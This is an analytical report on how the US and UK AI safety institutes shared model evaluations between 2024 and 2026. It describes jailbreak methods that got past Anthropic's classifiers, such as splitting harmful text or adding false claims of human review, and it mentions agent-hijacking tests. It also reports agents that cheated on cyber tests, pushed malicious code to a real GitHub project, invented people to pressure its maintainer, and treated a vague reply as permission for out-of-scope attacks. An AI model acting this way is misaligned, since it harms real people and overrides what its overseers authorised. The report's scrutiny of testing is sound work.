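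The institutes were also willing to embarrass the developer by reporting that known attacks could defeat the safeguards of a named product already on sale. Either Anthropic's terms allowed this or the company did not object. The institutes left out anything that would help a reader repeat the attacks. Even the attack labels differ between the American and British chapters, so readers cannot easily match them up.

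The gaps in the published record do not show what the institutes told each other. American staff may have seen the British biology findings in full. The two teams said they had worked together on interpreting their findings, which would have been hard to do in biology if one side had withheld all its results. The British team may instead have discussed only its methods, or shared a general conclusion without the scores. The unpublished results may also have gone to other parts of the British government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute works with the country's national security agencies.

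The institutes disclosed one case in which they had shared sensitive material. The US institute tested the model with a private attack that the UK institute had developed against the June version of Sonnet. It also used a public attack that UK institute staff had modified, but the UK results do not include that attack. Both institutes tried the private attack on harmful requests from the same public collection, although they graded the answers differently. This was the closest they came to repeating each other's tests.

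The UK institute shared the private attack with the US institute even though the attack worked on a product that people were already using. This suggests that by autumn 2024 the two could exchange more than headline scores, at least about safeguards. The exchange is public only because the US institute listed the sources of its attacks when it described its methods. If British staff had described their biology findings to the Americans in a meeting, the technical report would not have needed to mention it.

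## The joint test of OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The second joint test covered o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Staff at both institutes tested the model and gave OpenAI their findings before its release on 5 December 2024. On 18 December, 13 days after the release, the institutes published a technical report and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They had taken four weeks to publish after the Sonnet launch.

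As in October, each institute ran its own tests and wrote its own chapters. OpenAI mentioned the testing in the safety document it issued with o1 but left out the results, as Anthropic had done. For both models, the public learned the results from the institutes, and only after the launch.

### A narrower test of an unfinished version

The institutes covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development. They published nothing on safeguards, which had been the fourth subject of the October report, and gave no reason. Most likely, OpenAI had not finished the safeguards. The institutes noted that the version they tested lacked the full set of mitigations planned for the public release, so a jailbreak that worked on it might have failed on the product. But they may instead have run out of time, or tested the safeguards and kept the results private. OpenAI may have objected to publication,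 since the October report had revealed that known attacks defeated a competitor's safeguards.

The UK institute wrote that time constraints prevented it from assessing the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. British experts did not report working through failed cyber tasks with the model, although they had done so with Sonnet.

The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. In an agent test, the testing software can run a command only if the model writes it in the right form. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. When problems remained after the full set of tests, they went back to the practice tasks, made more changes and ran the full set again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the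 released model's abilities.

### A narrow gain on the American cyber tasks

The task counts below are derived from the percentages and per-task results that US AISI and UK AISI published.

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US, 40 Cybench tasks, pass@10 | 45% (18 tasks) | 35% (14): upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview |
| US, 40 Cybench tasks, single attempts | 34.5% | 29.8%: upgraded Sonnet |
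| UK, non-expert tasks, pass@10 | 79% | 90%: upgraded Sonnet |
| UK, 13 apprentice tasks, pass@10 | 46% or 36%, depending on the page | 46%: upgraded Sonnet |

On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, and three that no other model did. All three were cryptography challenges, which require finding a weakness in a scheme for encoding or protecting data.

The ten-point lead is only slightly larger than the 8-point standard error of o1's score. But the models attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved all 14 that the upgraded Sonnet solved plus four more. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, o1 would have solved all four about one time in 16. The results for single tasks are more persuasive. o1 solved one of the cryptography challenges in all ten attempts, while the four other models failed it in all 40 of theirs. Of the other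 two, o1 solved one in three of its attempts and the other in one.

The improvement therefore looks real but narrow. NIST concluded that, except in cryptography, o1 performed largely the same as the other models. Like them, it solved none of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

The US institute also retested the older models, and the ranking of the two Sonnet versions reversed. The upgraded version now solved 14 Cybench challenges and the June version solved 13.

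On the UK institute's non-expert tasks, o1 scored 11 percentage points below the upgraded Sonnet. If the institute still had 29 tasks at that level, as in October, o1 solved 23 and Sonnet solved 26. The institute judged that o1 was within the margin of error of the best existing models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also added o1-preview to its reference models, so the two institutes now meant much the same thing by "best reference model".

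In extra testing of o1-preview, which was already on sale, the UK institute found that the model could warn users when a technique it recommended might trigger security monitoring, and advise them on how to avoid this. The institute thought that o1 could probably do the same. This finding is more directly relevant to an attacker than any of the scores above, but the institute published it in two sentences, without naming the techniques.

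### Two British scores for the same tasks

The technical report contains two different scores for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks. The summary that opens the cyber chapters lists 46%, level with the best reference model. The results section, six pages later, lists 36%, compared with 46% for the upgraded Sonnet. NIST used the lower figure in its web summary, which still showed it after an update in February 2025.

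The lower figure, 36%, cannot be right, because solving four of the 13 tasks gives 31% and solving five gives 38%. The UK institute had 14 apprentice tasks in October, and five out of 14 is 36%, so somebody may have divided by the old total. Or somebody may have copied o1's score on the apprentice tasks that involve finding flaws, which is also 36%.

The upgraded Sonnet's score also changed, from 36% of 14 tasks in October to 46% of 13 in December. The UK institute did not explain why there was one task fewer in December. The higher score could have come from luck, a better agent or a change in how reviewers rated the tasks.

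The contradiction barely affects an assessment of risk, because it concerns only one or two tasks. But it suggests that the institutes did not check each other's chapters closely, since both put their names to the report and comparing the two passages could have revealed the problem. The American chapters contain a similar mistake. The US institute wrote that it had averaged o1's results over nine AI-development tasks, but it listed results for only eight, and its published average matches those eight.

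The rush to publish may explain both mistakes. In October and November, staff at the two institutes were also testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore's institute and meeting weekly to coordinate, according to NIST.

None of this proves that either side withheld data. American staff could have had every British result and still missed a wrong percentage in a chapter they hadn't written. The UK institute did not publish its cyber results task by task, so an outside reader cannot tell which figure is correct, though an American colleague with the full results could have found out by counting.

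### Biology, software and AI development

The UK institute again withheld its biology findings. On the American multiple-choice questions, o1 appeared weaker than human experts in four of the five groups and similar to them on reading tables. It matched the experts on cloning when the testers ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The US institute also rewrote 200 questions about DNA and protein sequences as free-response questions, and most models did worse on them. This suggests that the answer choices had been helping the models, although the grader also marked o1 wrong for near misses such as 380 instead of 379.

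In AI development, o1 averaged 48% on the US institute's scale, against 49% for the best reference model. In the UK institute's tests, o1 scored 50% on software engineering, against 67% for the upgraded Sonnet, and 57% on general reasoning, against 58% for o1-preview. Faults in the early version may have lowered some of these scores. In one UK test of whether the model noticed that a tool was giving wrong answers, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%.

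### A British framework in American tests

As in October, the US institute ran Cybench and its AI-development tasks on Inspect, the UK institute's testing framework. Inspect lets a tester set up a multi-step task, run different models on it and score them the same way. It also keeps detailed logs of each run, as the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* explains.

British testing tools had therefore become part of the US institute's ordinary work. This required very little trust, because the Americans could have downloaded Inspect without asking at any time from 10 May 2024, the release date given in the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

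Work also passed from the US to the UK. The US institute adapted AgentDojo, a set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich, to run on Inspect. The tests measure whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. According to NIST, US staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding new attacks, including ones that try to steal a database or send phishing messages automatically. They released the code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Inspect Evals, a British-hosted collection of ready-made tests, now includes AgentDojo. Its entry, *AgentDojo*, credits the American additions to a joint red-teaming exercise with the UK institute, so the two institutes attacked AI agents together at least once outside their two published model tests.

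A common framework could also make confidential sharing easier. If both institutes store their logs in the same format, one can open and search the other's transcripts without converting them. The institutes would still need legal permission, security and a willingness to share.

Private tests are harder to share than tools. There is no sign that the US institute ran any of the UK institute's private cyber tasks. The UK institute did not own all its tests. It had adapted just over half of its software and reasoning task families from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and many of those came from METR's private collection. It may have needed METR's consent to share them with the US institute.

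### US security agencies and the transcripts

After the automated scoring, the US institute's cyber experts read transcripts of o1 and the reference models attempting Cybench, as did experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks. They considered how hard and realistic the tasks were, and each model's strengths and limits in real operations. The October report did not describe a review of this kind.

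The institutes disclosed that the review took place but did not publish the reviewers' opinions, which may have been the most sensitive part of the American cyber work. An NSA expert's view of which abilities would help in a real attack could reveal what the agency worries about or can do itself, whereas a transcript of a model attempting Cybench reveals little because the benchmark is public.

The US institute had recently gained a formal way to bring in such experts. On 20 November 2024 it announced that it would chair a taskforce on AI and national security, made up entirely of US agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA and the cybersecurity agency among the first members, along with the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, which helped with the American biology tests of o1. The institutes did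 not mention the taskforce in their report, but the review may have been some of its earliest work.

The institutes named no British counterpart to the American reviewers. The UK institute's early cyber testing had drawn on the National Cyber Security Centre, so British security experts may have read the UK transcripts without public credit. They may also have heard the American reviewers' conclusions through the older relationship between the NSA and GCHQ, which would not appear in a report by two civilian institutes.

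### Did either institute read the other's transcripts?

The public record does not show whether the institutes shared transcripts with each other. Neither reported giving its transcripts to the other or receiving any, although the US institute named the two agencies that had read its own. The institutes again said they had worked together on interpreting the findings. Transcripts would have made this easier, but the institutes could also have done it by discussing scores and describing typical failures.

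A complete exchange of transcripts seems unlikely, at least for the software and reasoning tests. The UK institute acknowledged that it had not manually inspected all its runs on many of these tasks, and that a badly formatted answer might have counted as a failure. If British staff did not have time to read all their own transcripts, American staff probably did not read them all either. Either team could still have sent the other a few puzzling or alarming examples, which would have been more useful than thousands of routine logs.

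The American review shows that the US institute could pass transcripts of an unreleased OpenAI model to other parts of its own government. OpenAI's terms must have allowed this, or at least not prevented it, but they may have treated sharing with British readers differently. The UK institute had its own access to o1, so OpenAI had less reason to worry about revealing the model to British testers. But the American transcripts also contained the US institute's prompts and methods, and the US government could have had its own reasons for not sharing those with the UK.

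## Cooperation without joint reports, 2025 to September 2026

For 19 months after the o1 report, the two institutes published no joint model evaluations. Their third joint report, released on 23 July 2026, covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's list of publications included no joint report with the US institute on an American model since the one on o1.

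The institutes continued to test American models, sometimes together. The public learned about this work from the developers or from the UK institute alone.

### Security mandates with different beneficiaries

Both institutes shifted towards security when they were renamed in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) explained that President Trump's AI Action Plan had assigned the US institute to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, such as malicious hackers. An update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) said the US institute's new mission stressed American leadership in AI standards, national security and innovation.

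AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the UK institute's own work with developers is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems.

Finding a flaw in an American product and getting it fixed served both institutes' mandates. Publishing a worrying result about that product fitted the British mandate better, because NIST also described the US institute's staff as protecting American AI innovations.

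### Safeguard tests with the developer in the middle

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of safeguard testing by the two institutes. Both companies gave much more detail about access and repairs than they had about the 2024 tests.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes worked on different problems. The US institute examined ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. Its staff found two new security flaws. At first they thought the product's other defences made these useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session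 and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
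- internal guidance on which biological requests to block
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse
- test conditions in which OpenAI had turned off selected protections and account bans

British testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The British testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others led to changes in enforcement or further training of the filters. OpenAI did not say how long these responses took, so the one-day fix of the American findings may not be typical.

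Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how each institute tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers could use versions of the models with no, partial or full protection. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success.

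Red-teamers found that some attacks could get past Anthropic's classifiers by disguising harmful text, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or adding false claims about human review. Anthropic patched the weakness involving false review claims. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic gave no repair times, and it credited most of the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which government.

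In September 2025 the developers published the results themselves, and the institutes referred readers to them. This reversed the practice of 2024, when the institutes had published the results and the developers had only mentioned the tests. The UK institute and NIST each issued a statement of a few paragraphs. NIST added that the US institute had completed its research and evaluations "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute".

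It is hard to tell how close that partnership was. The institutes studied different risks for OpenAI, so they could have divided up the work and exchanged very little. They had more reason to share findings when they both attacked the same Anthropic system. Anthropic also gave testers documents on known vulnerabilities. If these included flaws the institutes had found, each government could have learned about the other's work from the company.

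This arrangement suited the immediate purpose of repairing the flaws, which only the developer could do. But it also made the developer the only party certain to have both sets of findings, and the developer chose what to tell the public. Both companies described weaknesses they had fixed or were working on, but neither gave a full list of what the testers had found or the number of flaws still unfixed.

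Even the UK institute's favourable verdict on OpenAI's safeguards reached the public through OpenAI. By the end of the intensive testing, the institute reportedly thought that finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the attacker before they found one.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, six days after the companies' posts, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum in which they again promised to exchange talent between the institutes. The institutes were a small part of the deal, which also covered subjects such as quantum computing and nuclear energy.

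A week after the signing, NIST said the institutes were continuing to develop best practice in measurement and standards and to improve understanding of the most advanced models. This was narrower than the 2024 promise to share information across the breadth of their activities. NIST did not mention sharing findings about particular models, although the earlier promise may have remained in force.

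In December 2025 the US government suspended the deal in a dispute over British trade barriers. This showed that a disagreement about food standards or taxes on technology companies could hold up cooperation on technology. The suspension does not seem to have stopped the institutes from working together, since they tested and reported on Kimi K3 seven months later.

### British results with and without names

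The UK institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to UK AISI, the report drew on two years of tests and covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. It did not name the models. The report found that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. Computer Weekly also reported that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that normally requires up to ten years of experience.

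An ally can use trends of this kind to judge how fast the danger is growing, but not to decide what to do about a particular product. The UK government wrote in a factsheet on the report that the institute's findings also fed into "day-to-day engagement" with companies, national security partners and international counterparts. The institute could have shared more specific results that way. The factsheet did not name the United States or describe what the counterparts received.

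Anonymity also hid the difficulty of comparing results. Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of standard methods across the British and American institutes. The companies were apparently still dealing with two approaches almost two years after the memorandum had put a shared approach to evaluations first on its list.

In spring 2026 the UK institute began to publish cyber results for named American models again, this time without a US co-author. In April it reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May the figure rose to six of ten, according to a second-hand report in Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

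The large rise is based on only 20 attempts. If the nine successes had been distributed at random, the second ten attempts would have included six or more of them nearly one time in five. The change between April and May was less important than the fact that a model could finish the attack at all. The AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

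The UK institute also published unflattering comparisons, naming five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 that had broken the rules of its cyber tests, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. During a task that staff had set up wrongly and that no model could have solved, one model used an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

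### Agents that acted against real people

On 28 July 2026, a week after that publication, the UK institute's security staff discovered a more serious case when they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Staff stopped all the related tests within an hour and published an account, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a week later.

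The institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

That leaves nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, about a fifth, and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and files on GitHub that later agents found and used.

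In the worst sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not establish whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

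AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It informed GitHub and other affected parties, planned an independent review by METR, and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. Its detailed public report did not mention the US institute, but it gave other testing bodies much of what they needed to avoid the same mistake. American officials may also have received a private warning.

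Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered a second outside evaluator's disclosure on the same day, and both developers had already reported incidents in their own tests. The British case still mattered for access, because a developer that lends a government an unreleased model with its filters off depends on that government to contain it.

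The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them. When the institute reported on a harder simulated network in December, the researchers said they had run every test with the internet off (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A network error had still given the models more access at the start than the institute intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

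### A British warning about GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute used what it had learned from the July incident to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that British testers had the model before its release, but that by 25 September Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing.

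This time the internet was simulated, and the institute counted how often a model attacked software outside the scope of its task. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often sent a request for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The attacks became only occasional after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

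OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, had given a more reassuring picture. It described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured behaviour across ordinary coding work, while the UK institute tested Astra with the cyber filters off, in a recreation of a situation where an earlier model had gone wrong. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed that the institute's environment was a simulation. But a reader of OpenAI's summary alone would not have expected Astra to do more than four times worse than its predecessor in any test of this kind.

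The institute published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the 3 September release. It is unclear when OpenAI or the US government received the findings. If they received them before the release, they could have considered them when deciding on the launch and its safeguards.

### What the US institute published

No American report on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra appears in the public record. The US institute was still testing American models, but the reports it published were about Chinese ones.

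In September 2025 the US institute reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST 2025). It later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models (NIST). In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from Z.ai. It issued five such reports between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security by a former State Department official who had led American AI diplomacy.

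| Model | Published by the UK institute | Published by the US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber results, April and May 2026 | No known report |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber results, spring 2026 | No known report |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rates of unauthorized attacks, September 2026 | No known report |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber comparison with closed models, July 2026 | Full assessment, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Joint report, July 2026 | Joint report, July 2026 |

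Both institutes assessed GLM-5.2, which allows a rare comparison of their separate conclusions. CAISI (2026) found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the same month, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The two estimates agree, but the institutes may have reached them either independently or after comparing their work.

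The US institute's silence about American models probably had more than one cause. Developers' contracts may have restricted publication, and the White House's June 2026 instruction to stop publishing may also have contributed. Reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July, so the instruction either did not cover Chinese models or allowed exceptions.

Delays could also come from within the government, even when no developer's contract was involved. The former official wrote in Just Security that the institute tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

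The developers' own publications supply only some of the missing information. Anthropic lists both institutes among its outside testers, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the 2025 safeguard work included a pooled score from the institutes. The report on Kimi K3 came closest to giving pooled results on American models.

### A joint report on a Chinese model

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Anyone could then download the model and remove its safeguards. The institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, one week after the release. They had taken longer to publish after the releases of Sonnet and o1, even though they had begun testing both models before launch.

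The published results also suggest that the institutes worked together more closely than in 2024. The 2024 reports had separate British and American chapters, whereas CAISI (2026) attributes every test to "UK AISI / CAISI". The institutes used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on which the UK institute had tested Mythos Preview, but the charts credit the US institute. Either American staff ran the British test or the British shared detailed results from it. Nothing in the 2024 reports suggests that the institutes had shared a private cyber test in this way.

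| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on both tests, but it finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

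In the report's text, the institutes did not name the leading American models and mostly gave their results as averages. They were more specific about earlier tests on The Last Ones, in which the most capable closed models had finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The UK institute had published scores for such models by name on its own only weeks before, so secrecy about the numbers cannot fully explain the lack of detail. The US institute or the developers may have objected to a joint government document that ranked American products. The averages also served the report's purpose of showing how far the Chinese model lagged behind.

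The former official took the speed of the work as proof that the US government, given clear direction, could test a new model with an ally and publish within days. But Kimi K3 was an unusually easy case. The model was already on sale, so the institutes needed no early access and probably owed its developer no confidentiality. The findings embarrassed a Chinese company and reassured readers about the American lead. With an unreleased American model, the institutes would have had to work out what the developer allowed them to share, and the US government would have had a domestic company to protect.

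## American limits on British access to new models in 2026

Six weeks before the Kimi K3 report, the US government used an export order to cut off all foreign access to two Anthropic models. In September the White House made its request about British testers, which it reportedly dropped in October. These decisions concerned access to models, and there is no public sign that the US government also told its own institute to stop sharing findings with the British one.

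### The export order of June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

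The order therefore explains why Fable 5 disappeared three days after its launch. Bloomberg was almost certainly referring to the same order in September when it wrote, in an article carried by Business Standard, that the US had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the justification as concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. That wording matches the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the act was probably the legal basis. Mondaq calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls focused on the chips and tools behind AI.

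A finding about safeguards prompted the order. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that a company, which CNN identified as Amazon, told the government it had found a way around Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick.

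The order lasted 18 days. In the last week of June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organizations (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

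The UK institute does not appear to have had an exemption. Anthropic mentioned it only as one of several bodies that had attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The partial reopening in late June covered only American organizations. Working from the institute's San Francisco office would not have helped British staff, since the order applied to foreign nationals even inside the United States. The Commerce Department may have given the testers a licence, but nobody has disclosed one. By late July the institute was running Mythos 5 in the tests that led to the GitHub incident, so any loss of access was short.

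Many American security specialists opposed the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter to Lutnick and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order on X with the words "America First. Always".

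Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". By the end of June, companies had seen the government restrict one developer's models by legal order and another's by request. A company that later received a request about British testers therefore had reason to think that refusing might lead to an order.

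### Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September alongside Fable 5.1. It gave Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations and did not let the UK institute test it before launch. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

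Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organization outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that the institute's relationships with developers let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported.

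Some headlines claimed more than his letter supports. Anthropic had not singled out Britain, and the institute was still getting at least one leading model from another company. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also lacked Mythos 5.1. It began testing the older Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of talks.

The loss still mattered because Mythos 5.1 was the version with relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic did not sell it to the public. Testers who miss the period before launch can buy most commercial models afterwards and run the same tests late, but the institute could not do that with Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 was related to Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5 was to Fable 5, British testers could have learned something about the underlying model by using Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers, but its safeguards would have interfered with their cyber tests.

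Anthropic did not explain its decision about the institute. It said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that the government had some influence over who received the model, but does not show how much.

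The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the withheld model in the House of Commons on 9 September. In the reply quoted by LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke of AI's general risks and benefits to national security but did not mention the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

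Outside government, The Next Web collected sharper reactions:

- Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.
- Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.
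- Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more of the same and thought it "unserious" to build a British AI strategy on the institute for longer than two years.
- Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech.

Newton-Rex's remedy would not have worked in this case, at least not directly. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. The law also could not exempt a company from an American export order. It would have more effect on a developer that wanted British customers and faced at most an informal request from Washington.

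### The request from the National Cyber Director's office

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross led. A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them.

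According to CNA, Politico relied on that official and on a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg the next day. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good, because officials from both governments confirmed it, although all three sources were anonymous. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The text of the request is not public, so outsiders do not know which models it covered, how long a review could take or whether a company could ask for an exception.

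The date of the request is also unknown, so it is hard to say whether it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated that it did. Mint reported only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far. If the White House made the request after 1 September, Anthropic had already withheld the model. If the White House made it in August, it is unclear why Britain was still able to test GPT-6 Astra before 3 September. OpenAI could have received American clearance in time, obtained an exception or ignored the request.

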